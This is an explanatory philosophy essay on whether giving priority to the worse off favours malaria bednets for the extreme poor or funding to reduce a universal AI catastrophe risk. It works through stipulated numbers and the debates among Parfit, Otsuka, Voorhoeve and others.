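# Priority to the worse off when weighing extreme poverty against universal AI risk

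## What is the choice between aid to the poorest and reducing a risk everyone shares?

Many moral philosophers think a benefit of a given size matters more when it goes to someone whose life is going badly. This view, called giving priority to the worse off, seems to be a reason to spend charitable money on the poorest people in the world. Its implications are less clear when the money could instead reduce a risk that everyone shares, including the poorest, such as a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) that would kill everyone.

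Suppose a donor can fund only one of two projects. The first, Aid, lowers the risk of early death for some people in extreme poverty, for instance by giving them bednets against malaria. The second, Protection, makes an AI catastrophe slightly less likely, for instance by funding research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. In Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* (AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which funds bednets), Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author discuss a closely related choice and favour the bednets on the basis of one moral theory, contractualism.

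About one person in ten lives in extreme poverty, which the World Bank (2026) defines as living on less than $3 a day. A universal AI risk is the risk that an AI catastrophe kills everyone, rich and poor. No such catastrophe has ever happened, so every estimate of its probability is a judgement. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he thinks the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is above 10%. He added that the risk from present models is low and that he worries about much more capable future systems, as Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports.

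The same month, Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, estimated a 4% risk over one year and 15% over three that humans permanently lose control of AI. He wrote that after such a loss "most people could die", so these are not estimates of extinction risk. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the finding that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. That is compatible with Hubinger's view, which concerns later systems. Specialists disagree a lot. When a 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

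The time frame matters here because, if the danger comes within a decade or so, most of its victims would be people alive now.

### Setting future generations aside

Arguments for reducing the risk of extinction often rest on the enormous number of people who might live later. Those arguments would favor reducing the risk over aid in almost any comparison, but they depend on the disputed premise that it would be a terrible loss if future people never came to exist. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves them out by taking what he calls a person-affecting perspective, considering only the interests of people who already exist.

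Much of the case for Protection still holds under the restriction. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They suppose it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points. By their definition, such a catastrophe kills at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that means at least 181,500 lives saved in expectation. This benefit is worth $646 billion when each life is valued at $7 million, the low end of the range the US Department of Transportation uses, and the total is discounted steeply for delay. About four-fifths of the life-years saved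 would go to Americans already living.

The 0.1-point figure is a judgement that Shulman and Thornley make plausible but don't prove. Their method also leaves out priority to the worse off. It values safety by what Americans would pay for it, so it doesn't show whether the same money would do more good, morally speaking, among people far poorer than nearly any American.

Donors already face this choice. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the IPO price. The philosopher Peter Singer told Pollard that this was a once-in-a-lifetime chance to act on extreme poverty. But many of the company's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), favours AI safety as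 well as global health. Coefficient Giving, a large funder, already supports both. In July 2026 it announced a $1 billion gift to the charity evaluator GiveWell, as described in the forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*. It also funds Redwood Research, which works on AI risk, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. A fund of that size can support both causes, but it must still choose between them with each additional grant.

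### An example with stipulated numbers

The figures below are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, not estimates of what any charity achieves. The equal cost of the two options is also an assumption.

Aid cuts the risk of early death by 1 percentage point for each of 100,000 very poor people. Protection cuts the risk of early death by one in a million for each of the world's 8 billion people, of whom 800 million are very poor.

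| | Aid | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 100,000 | 8 billion |
| Cut in each person's risk of early death | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths averted | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Of these, among the very poor | 1,000 | 800 |

"Expected" deaths averted are the number of people times the cut in each one's risk. The phrase can mislead because it covers two different situations. If the 100,000 people whom Aid reaches face separate risks, as people at risk of malaria roughly do, Aid will almost certainly save about 1,000 of them. Protection will almost certainly save nobody, but it has a one-in-a-million chance of saving all 8 billion people. That averages to 8,000 people saved, although there is no possible outcome in which Protection saves 8,000 people.

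The comparison depends heavily on the stipulation that Protection lowers the risk by one in a million. Rethink Priorities say it is common to assume that efforts against extinction might lower the risk by one in 10,000. With that figure, Protection averts 800,000 expected deaths, and Aid reduces risk for each person it reaches by only 100 times as much as Protection does, down from 10,000 times. They concede that if AI risk is high enough, and a donor can reduce it by enough, Protection is the better choice even under the theory they use to defend bednets.

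### Well-being levels

Counting deaths ignores how well people live and how much they lose by dying. Including these requires giving each person a well-being level (called "utility" in much of the literature), a number for how well that person's life goes, on a scale that allows comparison between people. For this kind of reasoning, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1997) needed to assume only that some people can be worse off than others in ways that matter morally, and that they can be worse off by degrees. Exact numbers are more precise than anyone's knowledge of well-being, but they let us see what a theory implies.

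The numbers in the example measure lifetime well-being, or how well a whole life goes, with 0 for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. The typical very poor person has a level of 36 if they survive and 16 if they die early, compared with 81 and 49 for the typical better-off person. The example puts everyone in one of these two groups, although many real people fall somewhere in between. For instance, it counts a family living on $4 a day as better-off, which puts its members at 81 if they survive.

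The very poor person loses 20 by dying early, while the better-off person loses 32, which is a reason to think that the better-off person's safety matters more. But the better-off person who dies early has still had a better life, at 49, than the very poor person who survives, at 36, which is a reason to think that the very poor person's safety matters more. The example is designed to include both facts because anyone who gives priority to the worse off has to decide how much the very poor person's lower level counts against the better-off person's larger loss.

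### Claims and how to combine them

A person has a claim on a donor's help when an available option would make that person better off. Everyone alive has a claim to Protection, and the 100,000 people whom Aid would reach also have a claim to Aid.

One natural measure of a person's stake is their expected gain, which is the size of the benefit times the change in its probability. Each person whom Aid reaches has an expected gain of 1% of 20, or 0.2. Protection gives a very poor person an expected gain of one millionth of 20, or 0.00002, and a better-off person one millionth of 32, or 0.000032. An Aid recipient's stake is therefore 6,250 times as large as the largest stake anyone has in Protection, even without giving extra weight to poverty.

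Priority to the worse off gives the poor person's gain more weight, but philosophers disagree about what the extra weight depends on. On the priority view, also called prioritarianism, a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms, regardless of how well off others are. On the competing claims view, which goes back to Otsuka and Voorhoeve's *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (2009), it also matters how badly off the person is relative to those whose interests conflict with theirs. Both views give extra weight to the very poor person's gain in this example, but they differ on how much and why.

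Another dispute concerns aggregation, which means adding up the claims or benefits of different people. If we add up the expected gains in the example, with no extra weight for anyone, Aid produces 20,000 units of well-being and Protection produces 246,400, about twelve times as much. Someone who rejects aggregation instead compares a person who stands to gain 0.2 from Aid with billions of people who each stand to gain less than 0.0001 from Protection, and does not count their number in Protection's favor.

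Judging the options ex ante means looking at each person's prospects before anyone knows how the risk turns out. The figures of 0.2 and 0.00002 are ex ante. Judging ex post means looking at how people end up in each possible outcome and weighting that outcome by its probability. No one gains 0.2 in any of these outcomes. A very poor person whose life is at stake ends up at 36 if they survive and 16 if they die, so surviving is worth 20 to them whether Aid or Protection saves them. Ex post, the difference is that Aid is nearly certain to save around 1,000 people, while Protection has a minute chance of saving 8 billion.

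### The poor on both sides

Protection averts 800 expected deaths among the very poor, only 200 fewer than Aid, so the choice is not simply between the poor and the rich. If Protection cut the risk by more than 1.25 in a million, it would avert more expected deaths among them than Aid, and a donor who cared only about the number of very poor people saved would have to switch from Aid to Protection.

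As the example stands, Aid would avert 200 more expected deaths than Protection among the very poor and 7,200 fewer among everybody else. The very poor don't have a common interest in Aid either, since it reaches only 100,000 of them. The other 799.9 million get nothing from it and would each be very slightly safer under Protection, so a donor couldn't justify Aid to them by its effect on their own survival.

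Aid's large advantage for each person depends on knowing whom it will reach. Rethink Priorities point out that giving to a bednet charity is usually more like picking people at random from some region, so the pool of possible beneficiaries is very large and the cut in risk for each may be fairly small. In the extreme case, a lottery among all 800 million very poor people would decide who gets Aid. Before the draw, each of them could expect a cut in risk of 1.25 in a million from Aid and 1 in a million from Protection. Aid's advantage per person would shrink from 10,000-fold to 25%, although Aid would still avert the same 1,000 expected deaths.

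## Why would being worse off strengthen a claim to help?

In the running example, a very poor person gains less from surviving than a better-off person does. Anyone who thinks the poor person's claim may still be stronger has to explain why being worse off should make up for gaining less. Philosophers often approach this question through the example of a family, following Thomas Nagel. In his essay "Equality", a parent has one healthy child and one with a disability. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish.

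Otsuka and Voorhoeve, in *Equality versus Priority* (2018), call the children Ann and Ben and put figures on how well their lives would go.

| | Ann (healthy) | Ben (disabled) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 60 | 39 | 99 |
| Suburb | 70 | 30 | 100 |

A utilitarian wants the largest total well-being and so picks the suburb, where Ann gains 10 and Ben loses only 9. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child, and many people agree that the family should move to the city, though they disagree about why.

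### Equality or priority

One answer is that inequality is unfair. Egalitarians, in this sense, think it bad in itself when some people are worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. The gap between the children is 40 in the suburb and 21 in the city, and narrowing it by 19 seems worth losing one unit of total well-being. Sensible egalitarians also want people to be better off, since otherwise they would have no reason to prefer two flourishing children to two miserable ones.

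Now suppose that Ann develops Ben's disability too. Nobody gains, but the inequality disappears, so an egalitarian has to say that things have become better in one respect. Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, called this the levelling-down objection and thought it had great force but was not decisive. Otsuka and Voorhoeve are not persuaded by it because they think it is clear that an unfairness has gone, even though Ann's disability is bad overall.

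An AI catastrophe would level down on an enormous scale. The gap between a better-off person and a very poor one is 45 if both survive (81 against 36) and 33 if both die early (49 against 16). Someone who measures inequality by this difference would have to accept that killing everybody made the world fairer in one way. That doesn't follow if inequality is measured by ratios, because the better-off person goes from 2.25 times the poor person's level to about 3 times.

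Parfit's priority view avoids the problem because the weight it gives a gain depends only on how well off the recipient is in absolute terms. We choose the option with the largest sum of weighted benefits. Raising Ben from 30 to 39 beats raising Ann from 60 to 70 if a unit of well-being counts for more than about 11% more at Ben's level than at Ann's. On this view, if Ann fell ill, well-being would be lost and nothing would be gained.

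Parfit compared being badly off to being high up a mountain, where people find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, Ben's treatment matters more because he is at 30, and it would matter just as much if Ann did not exist. Parfit suspected that Nagel would agree, in which case Nagel was defending priority in the language of equality. On this view, it also makes no difference whether people belong to the same community or have ever heard of each other, so a donor in California has the same reason to care about a low level of well-being in Malawi as about one next door.

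### One child with two possible futures

Otsuka and Voorhoeve reject the priority view. Their argument starts by combining the two children into one, Cathy, who is healthy now but has a 50% chance of developing Ben's disability. Her parent has to move permanently to either the city or the suburb before anyone knows whether she will develop it. In the city her well-being will be 60 if she stays healthy and 39 if she doesn't. In the suburb the figures are 70 and 30. Her expected well-being is therefore 49.5 in the city and 50 in the suburb, so the suburb is slightly better for her.

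On the usual form of the priority view, though, the parent should still choose the city. The 9 units Cathy would gain if she were worse off outweigh the 10 she would gain if she were better off, just as they did when the gains went to Ben and Ann. Otsuka and Voorhoeve find this hard to accept because only Cathy's well-being is at stake. The parent would be choosing against her interests without benefiting anyone else.

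Cathy's figures already reflect any reason a careful parent would have to insure her against the worse outcome. Otsuka and Voorhoeve define their measure so that one prospect scores higher than another exactly when a well-informed person who cared only about Cathy's interests would prefer it for her. If playing safe were in her interest, the city would have the higher score. So the prioritarian needs a reason to be more cautious on Cathy's behalf than her own good requires.

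Otsuka and Voorhoeve first made this argument in 2009 with a medical case, which Porter (2012) describes in *In Defence of the Priority View*. A person has a 50% chance of a very severe impairment, which would leave her unable even to sit up for much of the time, and a 50% chance of a slight one, which would limit how far she can walk. She can have only one of two treatments and has to take it in advance. One would reduce the very severe impairment to a severe one, so that she could sit up but would need help to move about. The other would cure the slight impairment. She is indifferent between the two treatments, which on this measure means that they have equal expected value for her.

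Otsuka and Voorhoeve think a stranger who had to choose for her could reasonably be indifferent too. A prioritarian stranger would have to pick the treatment for the very severe impairment, even if the patient herself slightly preferred the other one. But when there is a group of such people, half of whom will develop one impairment and half the other, Otsuka and Voorhoeve agree with the prioritarian that everyone should get the treatment for the very severe impairment. They cite surveys in which most people say the same.

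Otsuka and Voorhoeve acknowledge that Roger Crisp and several other philosophers don't accept their verdict about the single person. Porter points out that the surveys they cite for the group case don't establish that people share their view of the one-person case. He sees nothing strange in giving up a slightly better prospect to spare someone the risk of a life spent largely in bed. He thinks the obvious explanation is that help matters more if she turns out to be badly off, as prioritarians believe.

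Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, adds that people may take risks for themselves that others shouldn't take for them. If doctors can't find out what an unconscious patient wants, they ought to give extra weight to avoiding the worst result. I think this is how most people think about acting for others, but a simple rule of caution for doctors and guardians would give the same answer, so the example fits the priority view without supporting it much.

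If the patient can speak for himself, however, Parfit thinks the doctors should do what he prefers, because priority to the worse off is only one moral principle among several and respect for autonomy is another. Agmon and Hitchens (2019), in *Prioritarianism*, build a defence on this point. They accept that choosing for one person differs from choosing between people, but they attribute the difference to autonomy, which is relevant only when a single person's life is at stake.

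Otsuka and Voorhoeve try to rule this out by stipulating that the stranger knows nothing about the person's own attitudes. According to Agmon and Hitchens, the stipulation works only on two controversial assumptions: that welfare consists of an objective list of goods, and that rationality permits only a narrow range of attitudes to risk. Prioritarians who reject either assumption can answer that the example doesn't contain enough information to refute their view.

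This answer may still expose prioritarians to their own objection to egalitarianism. They criticised egalitarians for seeing something good in changes that are better for nobody, but if they send Cathy to the city, they choose an option that is better in prospect for nobody. Segall (2014), in *In Defense of Priority (and Equality)*, argues that the priority view survives Otsuka and Voorhoeve's objection but loses some of its advantage over egalitarianism. Parfit reasonably responds that the city is worse for Cathy only in expectation, and that she will actually be better off there if she becomes disabled, whereas blinding the sighted is actually better for no one.

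### Risks within one life and between two

In *Prioritarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, Otsuka (2012) distinguishes the complaint about Cathy's interests from a second complaint, that prioritarians treat a trade-off between two possible futures of one person just like a trade-off between two people. This second complaint doesn't depend on what Cathy's parent should do.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve illustrate it with a parent whose children, Denise and Edmund, would both be at 60 in the city. In the suburb, there is a 50% chance that the local school suits Denise and lifts her a little above 70, and a 50% chance that the school is poor and one child drops to 50. Suppose first that Denise would be the one to drop, and that her possible gain is just large enough to justify the risk, even after giving the bad outcome as much extra weight as anyone wants. If Edmund would drop instead, Otsuka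 and Voorhoeve think the parent should no longer take the risk. The parent could have told Denise that the risk was for her sake, but Edmund had nothing to gain from it.

On the usual priority view, nothing has changed. Either way, there is an even chance that one child is above 70 and the other at 60, and an even chance that one is at 60 and the other at 50, so the weighted sums are identical.

Porter denies that they ought to differ. Prioritarians already take the separateness of persons seriously, he argues, because they don't let a large gain to someone well off automatically make up for a smaller loss to someone badly off. And being able to justify a gamble to Denise doesn't mean that justice recommends it. He imagines Emma, who has killed someone and deserves ten years in prison. A judge could instead give her an even chance of fifteen years or immediate release. Her average sentence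 would fall to 7.5 years, but nobody who believes in deserved punishment would think this a reason to offer her the gamble.

The analogy between punishment and aid is a bit strained, because aid is meant to benefit the people who receive it, and most people don't think punishment is meant to benefit the criminal. Porter anticipates this objection and mentions Hegel, who believed that a criminal's honour requires punishment, but few readers will find that enough.

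Parfit, by contrast, accepts that the two situations differ. He thinks we should give priority to people whose prospects are worse as well as to people who end up worse off. In one of his examples, Jack can either live to 70 for certain or take an even chance of living to 60 or 90, which raises his life expectancy to 75. In the two-person version, Jack has an even chance of dying at 60 instead of 70, while Jill has an even chance of reaching 90 instead of 70. Jack's life expectancy falls to 65 and Jill's rises to 80. The gamble now gives Jack worse prospects than Jill, so a prioritarian has a reason against it that didn't exist when he could also gain.

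Otsuka and Voorhoeve concede that this version is better than the others, but object that it still misses something about shared risks. Suppose two families each have two children, every child has a 50% chance of Ben's disability, and the figures for city and suburb are the same as before. In one family, exactly one sibling will become disabled, while in the other, either both will or neither will. On Parfit's view, the case for the city is equally strong in both families, because each child's prospects and the expected sum of weighted benefits are the same. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think it is stronger in the family where only one child becomes disabled, because moving to the suburb would benefit the healthy child at the disabled child's expense. Siblings who share a fate have no such conflict, and the suburb gives both of them better prospects.

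The version of egalitarianism they prefer gives this result. It scores each outcome by the level of well-being that would be equally good if everyone had it. They suppose, for instance, that 70 and 30 is as good as 45 each, and that 60 and 39 is as good as 47 each. When both siblings are at the same level, there is no inequality to penalise, so only their expected well-being matters.

Parfit had already considered a pair of cases with this structure and saw no important difference between them. From each person's point of view, the chances and benefits are the same in both cases. He also pointed out that two people who share a fate don't share it with everyone else. If they both turn out badly off, they are worse off than most other people, so even an egalitarian has a reason to help them.

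This reply applies even to a universal risk. Rich and poor people share only the chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. Their levels of well-being differ before and after it, so the inequality between them remains whatever happens.

Parfit compares two hells. In one, fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony. In the other, a billion people each suffer one minute. The second contains somewhat more agony in total (about 1,900 years against 1,500), yet the first is clearly worse. Egalitarians can't explain this, since there is no inequality in either hell, while prioritarians can say that the fifteen are far worse off. That supports priority over equality as an explanation. But someone who refuses to add up a billion brief pains and weigh the total against a hundred years of agony will reach the same verdict without giving extra weight to the worse off.

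### Claims that compete

The dispute so far leaves room for views on which being worse off matters because people's interests conflict. Lange (2016), in *Restricted Prioritarianism or Competing Claims?*, sets out two of them. On both, a person's claim is stronger the more she stands to gain. They differ on how her level of well-being comes in:

- On the competing claims view, which Lange credits to Fleurbaey, Otsuka and Voorhoeve, the strength of her claim also depends on her level relative to others with whom her interests conflict.
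- On restricted prioritarianism, which Andrew Williams proposed in 2012, it also depends on her absolute level, and how others fare makes no difference to it. The extra weight for a low level applies only when the interests of different people conflict.

Both views allow Cathy's parent to choose the suburb, because no one else's interests conflict with Cathy's. Both favour the city for Ann and Ben. Otsuka and Voorhoeve say that Williams's view is promising and accounts for all the cases in their chapter, although they prefer to explain the cases by comparisons between people.

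Parfit doubts that the comparison adds anything. If Ben is worse off than Ann, a prioritarian can also say that he has the stronger claim, and we need to know only their two levels to say so. Parfit finds it implausible that Ben's claim grows because other people, whom the choice doesn't affect, are better off than he is.

In Lange's case Twin Trouble, a parent will have one of two pairs of twins, with equal probability. If Anne and Betty are born, Anne will have a moderate impairment and Betty a very severe, untreatable one. If Chloe and Daisy are born, Chloe will have a moderate impairment and Daisy will be in full health. The parent must decide now whether to move to the coast, where doctors could help Anne, or to the countryside, where they could help Chloe. On a scale where 1 is full health, treatment would raise Anne or Chloe from 0.5 to 0.7, while Betty would stay at 0.2 and Daisy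 at 1.

Lange thinks the parent should prepare to help Chloe, who would be worse off than her sister even after treatment. Anne would be better off than her own sister even without it. Restricted prioritarianism doesn't favour either girl, because their absolute levels and possible gains are the same. The competing claims view doesn't either, because only Anne and Chloe have claims and neither is worse off than the other. Lange therefore modifies it so that the strength of a person's claim depends on her level relative to everyone who exists alongside her, including people without claims. This makes Chloe's claim stronger. The modified view gives no reason to level down, since a claim is always a claim to become better off.

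The modification, then, is what separates the comparative approach from Williams's. Its value depends on whether one shares Lange's judgement, which is somewhat uncomfortable, since Anne would lose out on treatment because her sister is even more ill. Lange recognises that a prioritarian can reject this, but must then say that it doesn't matter which girl the parent prepares to help.

Philosophers still debate comparisons with merely possible people. O'Brien (2026), in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could Have Existed*, discusses a case of Otsuka's that prioritarians, but not egalitarians, seem able to explain. In that case, only one of two possible people will ever exist, so it has little bearing on a choice that affects people already alive.

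### Where the interests conflict between Aid and Protection

Compared with doing nothing, Protection makes everybody slightly safer and nobody worse off. Unlike Cathy's case, it involves no trade-off between one person's possible futures. On the priority view, the safety of the very poor still gets extra weight, but there is nothing for it to outweigh. On restricted prioritarianism, it gets no extra weight because no one's interests conflict.

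The conflict arises because the same money could pay for Aid, which is much better for the people it would reach and slightly worse for everyone else.

The conflict between Aid and Protection is unusual because it almost disappears once we know the outcome. In nearly every possible future, only Aid saves anyone, and choosing it leads to no one else's death. In the one-in-a-million case where Protection would have prevented a catastrophe, it is better for almost everyone, including most of the people Aid would have reached. The people bednets had saved from malaria would have died in the catastrophe anyway.

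Denise and Edmund were in a similar position. She would gain if the school was good and he would lose if it was bad, so her gain and his loss could never both happen. Otsuka and Voorhoeve still treat that as a conflict, since the move would improve her prospects at his expense. By the same standard, the interests of the people Aid would reach conflict with everyone else's. If only conflicts in final outcomes counted, there would be almost none here, and restricted prioritarianism would give the poor no extra weight.

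If we count it as a conflict, restricted prioritarianism weighs the two options as the priority view does. Saving a very poor person matters equally whichever project does it. Poverty therefore strengthens claims on both sides, for the 1,000 expected deaths that Aid averts and for the 800 that Protection averts among the very poor, so much of the extra weight cancels out.

The competing claims view is more favourable to Aid. The people Aid would reach have stronger claims because they are worse off than the 7.2 billion better-off people whose interests conflict with theirs. The other 799.9 million very poor people are just as far below the better-off, but their interests don't conflict with those of the better-off, because Protection makes both groups safer. Their interests conflict only with those of the people Aid would reach, who are about equally poor. So on Lange's statement of the view,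 being poorer than the rich does not strengthen a very poor woman's claim to protection from AI.

That may look arbitrary, as if her poverty stopped mattering once rich people would benefit too. A defender could answer that the boost is meant for deciding whom to help when we can't help both, and a donor who funds Protection helps both. The problem doesn't arise on Lange's modified view, because there a person's claim depends on how she compares with everyone alive, so poverty strengthens claims on both sides again.

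If a lottery among all the very poor decided who gets Aid, each of them would be slightly safer before the draw under Aid than under Protection, by 0.25 in a million. All of them would then have an interest in Aid, and all the better-off an interest in Protection, so the competing claims view would strengthen every very poor person's claim. But a very poor person would gain only 0.000005 in expectation from getting Aid rather than Protection, while a better-off person would gain 0.000032 from getting Protection rather than Aid, more than six times as much.

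## How do probability, size of benefit and prior welfare combine into one claim?

The strength of a person's claim depends on how much they stand to gain, how much the help changes their chance of gaining it, and how well off they already are. Philosophers who agree on these three factors can still reach different answers from the same figures, mostly because they disagree about how to measure a person's prior welfare when their future is uncertain.

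The size of the benefit is the easiest of the three factors to settle. In the running example, early death deprives a very poor person of 20 units of well-being and a better-off person of 32. Otsuka and Voorhoeve measure well-being so that a unit does its recipient the same amount of good at any level of well-being. The figures therefore already reflect the fact that a dollar helps a poor person more than a rich one, and priority to the worse off is an additional consideration.

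A person's expected gain depends on how much the probability changes, not on where it starts. A treatment that cuts the risk of early death from 10% to zero and one that cuts it from 100% to 90% both remove 10 percentage points. Either way, a very poor patient's expected level rises by 2.

Prior welfare is harder to specify than probability or size of benefit. A very poor person with a 10% risk of early death will probably end up with a welfare level of 36, but may end up with 16, and their expected welfare is 34. A theory that gives priority to the worse off needs a rule for which of these numbers measures how badly off the person is.

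### Two formulas

Prioritarians usually write the extra weight as a function, g, which turns a level of well-being into its moral value. The function is concave, so it always rises, but more and more slowly. If g is the square root, for example, raising well-being by 9 units, from 16 to 25, adds one unit of moral value (from 4 to 5). Adding another unit of moral value takes 11 more units of well-being, from 25 to 36.

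The ex ante rule applies g to the person's prospects:

claim = g(expected level with help) − g(expected level without help)

The ex post rule applies g to the ways the person's life could turn out, and brings in probability afterwards:

claim = cut in risk × [g(level if the person survives) − g(level if the person dies early)]

Suppose that help would remove a 10% risk of early death, and that g is the square root.

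| | Very poor person | Better-off person |
|---|---|---|
| Level if they survive | 36 | 81 |
| Level if they die early | 16 | 49 |
| Expected level without help | 34 | 77.8 |
| Expected gain, with no priority | 2 | 3.2 |
| Ex ante claim | √36 − √34 ≈ 0.169 | √81 − √77.8 ≈ 0.180 |
| Ex post claim | 0.1 × (6 − 4) = 0.2 | 0.1 × (9 − 7) = 0.2 |

Without priority, the better-off person's claim is 60% stronger. The ex ante rule reduces that lead to about 6%, and the ex post rule removes it completely. (The exact tie comes from the numbers and the choice of the square root.)

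The rules differ because only the ex post rule counts a person as badly off for having died early. Under the ex ante rule, the very poor person moves from 34 to 36, and the 16 they would have if they died early is only a small part of an average. Under the ex post rule, the whole gain from 16 to 36 counts, and the lowest part of it has the most weight. The ex post rule also strengthens the better-off person's claim, since early death would leave them at 49, but the effect is smaller because 49 is 60% of the level they would otherwise have had, compared with 44% for the very poor person.

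The ex ante rule also makes a claim depend on how much danger the person was in before getting help. If both people faced certain death and help cut the risk to 90%, their ex ante claims would be about 0.243 for the very poor person and 0.225 for the better-off one. Both claims are stronger than before, and the very poor person's is now the stronger of the two. Ex post, each claim is still 0.2.

Parfit's view, which gives weight to both prospects and outcomes, falls between the two rules. Weighting them equally would put the claims in the table at about 0.185 and 0.190. But Otsuka and Voorhoeve point out that Parfit never said how to balance the two kinds of priority when they conflict.

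The competing claims view has no standard formula for the weight it gives to being worse off than a rival. Here the very poor person is worse off whether we compare prospects or outcomes, since they have only 36 even if they survive and the better-off person has at least 49. But the very poor person's claim wins only if being worse off multiplies its weight by more than 1.6. If the rival were equally poor, the claim would get no extra weight, while the prioritarian figures in the table would stay the same.

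### Why a small chance makes a claim weaker

Almost everything people do puts somebody at a slight risk of death. In the United States there is roughly one fatal injury for every ten million car trips, and Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, points out that some of the victims are pedestrians. Yet nobody thinks it wrong to drive someone with a broken finger to hospital. The drive would be wrong if a pedestrian's claim against that tiny risk were as strong as a claim against certain death.

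So claims need some discount for improbability, and both formulas contain one, but which probability to use is less obvious. In *Risking Life and Limb*, Otsuka argues that we should discount by the chance that someone will suffer the harm, rather than by the chance that any particular person will.

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, discusses a case behind this proposal in which a government can stop a deadly pathogen in two ways. If it chooses the first, Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, will certainly lose a leg. The second will spread dust over 40 million Californians and kill exactly one of them, who has a genetic predisposition that nobody has identified. Each Californian's risk is one in 40 million, about as small as the risks people take when they cross a road. If we compare Bob's claim with each Californian's individually, Bob's is far stronger, and the government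 should let a person die to save his leg.

That seems wrong, because one Californian is already certain to die and we just don't know who. Otsuka and Steuwer agree on this, but they disagree about a case in which a roulette wheel picks the victim at random after the government has decided. Otsuka thinks the government should still sacrifice Bob's leg. Steuwer thinks it may choose the wheel, since no particular person faces certain death before the spin.

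In a further case, each Californian has an independent one-in-40-million chance of being shot by an automatic gun. The number of victims is now uncertain too, with a 63% chance of at least one death and a 26% chance of at least two. Otsuka holds that we should still prevent the greatest expected harm, and not favour people merely because we can identify them.

The choice of discount changes the comparison between Aid and Protection about a hundredfold. If we discount claims by each person's own risk, the strongest claim to Aid is 6,250 times as strong as the strongest claim to Protection. If we instead discount by the chance of saving someone, the strongest claim to Aid is worth nearly the full 20 instead of 0.2, because Aid is practically certain to save someone. The claims to Protection don't change, because in a catastrophe that kills everyone, the chance that someone dies is the same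 as the chance that any given person does. The ratio between the strongest claims therefore rises to about 625,000.

Otsuka's approach may still favour Protection overall, because Protection averts more expected deaths and he wants to prevent the greatest expected harm. Francis is unsure whether Otsuka would extend that aim to a small chance of a huge disaster, because in Otsuka's own cases somebody is likely to be harmed.

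### The trouble with judging by prospects

The best-known objection to ex ante views is that they favour identified people too much. Francis imagines a random lottery that will kill 800 of eight million New Yorkers. A rescuer can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian who is otherwise certain to die. Each New Yorker's risk is one in 10,000, so Ted has by far the strongest individual claim.

That matters most for people who limit aggregation. In T. M. Scanlon's example, which Steuwer quotes, a television worker is suffering agonising electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes, and most people think that no number of annoyed viewers could justify leaving him there. Yet many of them would let a million broken legs outweigh one person's two broken legs. The relevance view fits both judgements because it lets us add up weaker claims against a stronger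 one only if they are close enough to it in strength.

If we judge closeness by each person's prospects, a one-in-10,000 risk of death seems too weak to weigh against Ted's certain death, so the rescuer should save Ted and let 800 people die. Francis thinks this conclusion is plainly false. He then gives a more extreme case, in which a trillion out of a quintillion people on other planets will die, so each faces a one-in-a-million risk, while Ted stands to lose only a hand. The same reasoning implies that we should save Ted's hand and let the trillion people die.

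Johann Frick responds that individual claims are only part of morality, and that we also have reasons to make people better off, which favour saving the 800. Francis replies that we can't simply add up those reasons, because enough headaches would then outweigh deaths again. If we found a way to count them that gave the right answers in all these cases, it would be the theory we were looking for, and we wouldn't need the ex ante part.

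The objection is much weaker against the ex ante formula in the table, which places no limit on aggregation. With the square root, saving one very poor person from certain death is worth 2, while cutting the risk by one in 10,000 for each of 10,000 very poor people who are otherwise safe is worth about 1.67. Saving the identified person is therefore worth about 20% more, which is far too little to put Ted ahead of 800 others. A steeper g would increase the difference, and Francis notes that a prioritarian of this kind might give people facing certain death enough priority to save a hundred of them instead of 800 in expectation.

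A different argument does apply to the formula. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, describe two children, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. She can make only one of two medicines and must give it to both. One would leave both children with a well-being of 0.8, where 1 is the well-being of someone with full sight. The other would leave one child at 1 and the other at 0.65, with each child equally likely to be the better off.

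Each child can expect 0.825 from the gamble, so the ex ante rule recommends it, however steep g is. Suppose Teresa cares enough about the worse off to prefer 0.8 for both whenever she knows which child would get 0.65. Then she can tell in advance that she would prefer the equal medicine whichever way the gamble went. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think it would be irrational to choose the gamble merely because she doesn't yet know which child would do worse.

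This argument is strong, but there is a possible reply. Giving both children an equal chance of full sight might make the unequal result less unfair, and if that matters enough, Teresa could prefer the gamble even with full information. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept this. They also mention a real decision with the same structure. In 2009, a US task force advised against routine mammograms for women in their forties because the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefits, although screening would have helped some of those who would end up worst off.

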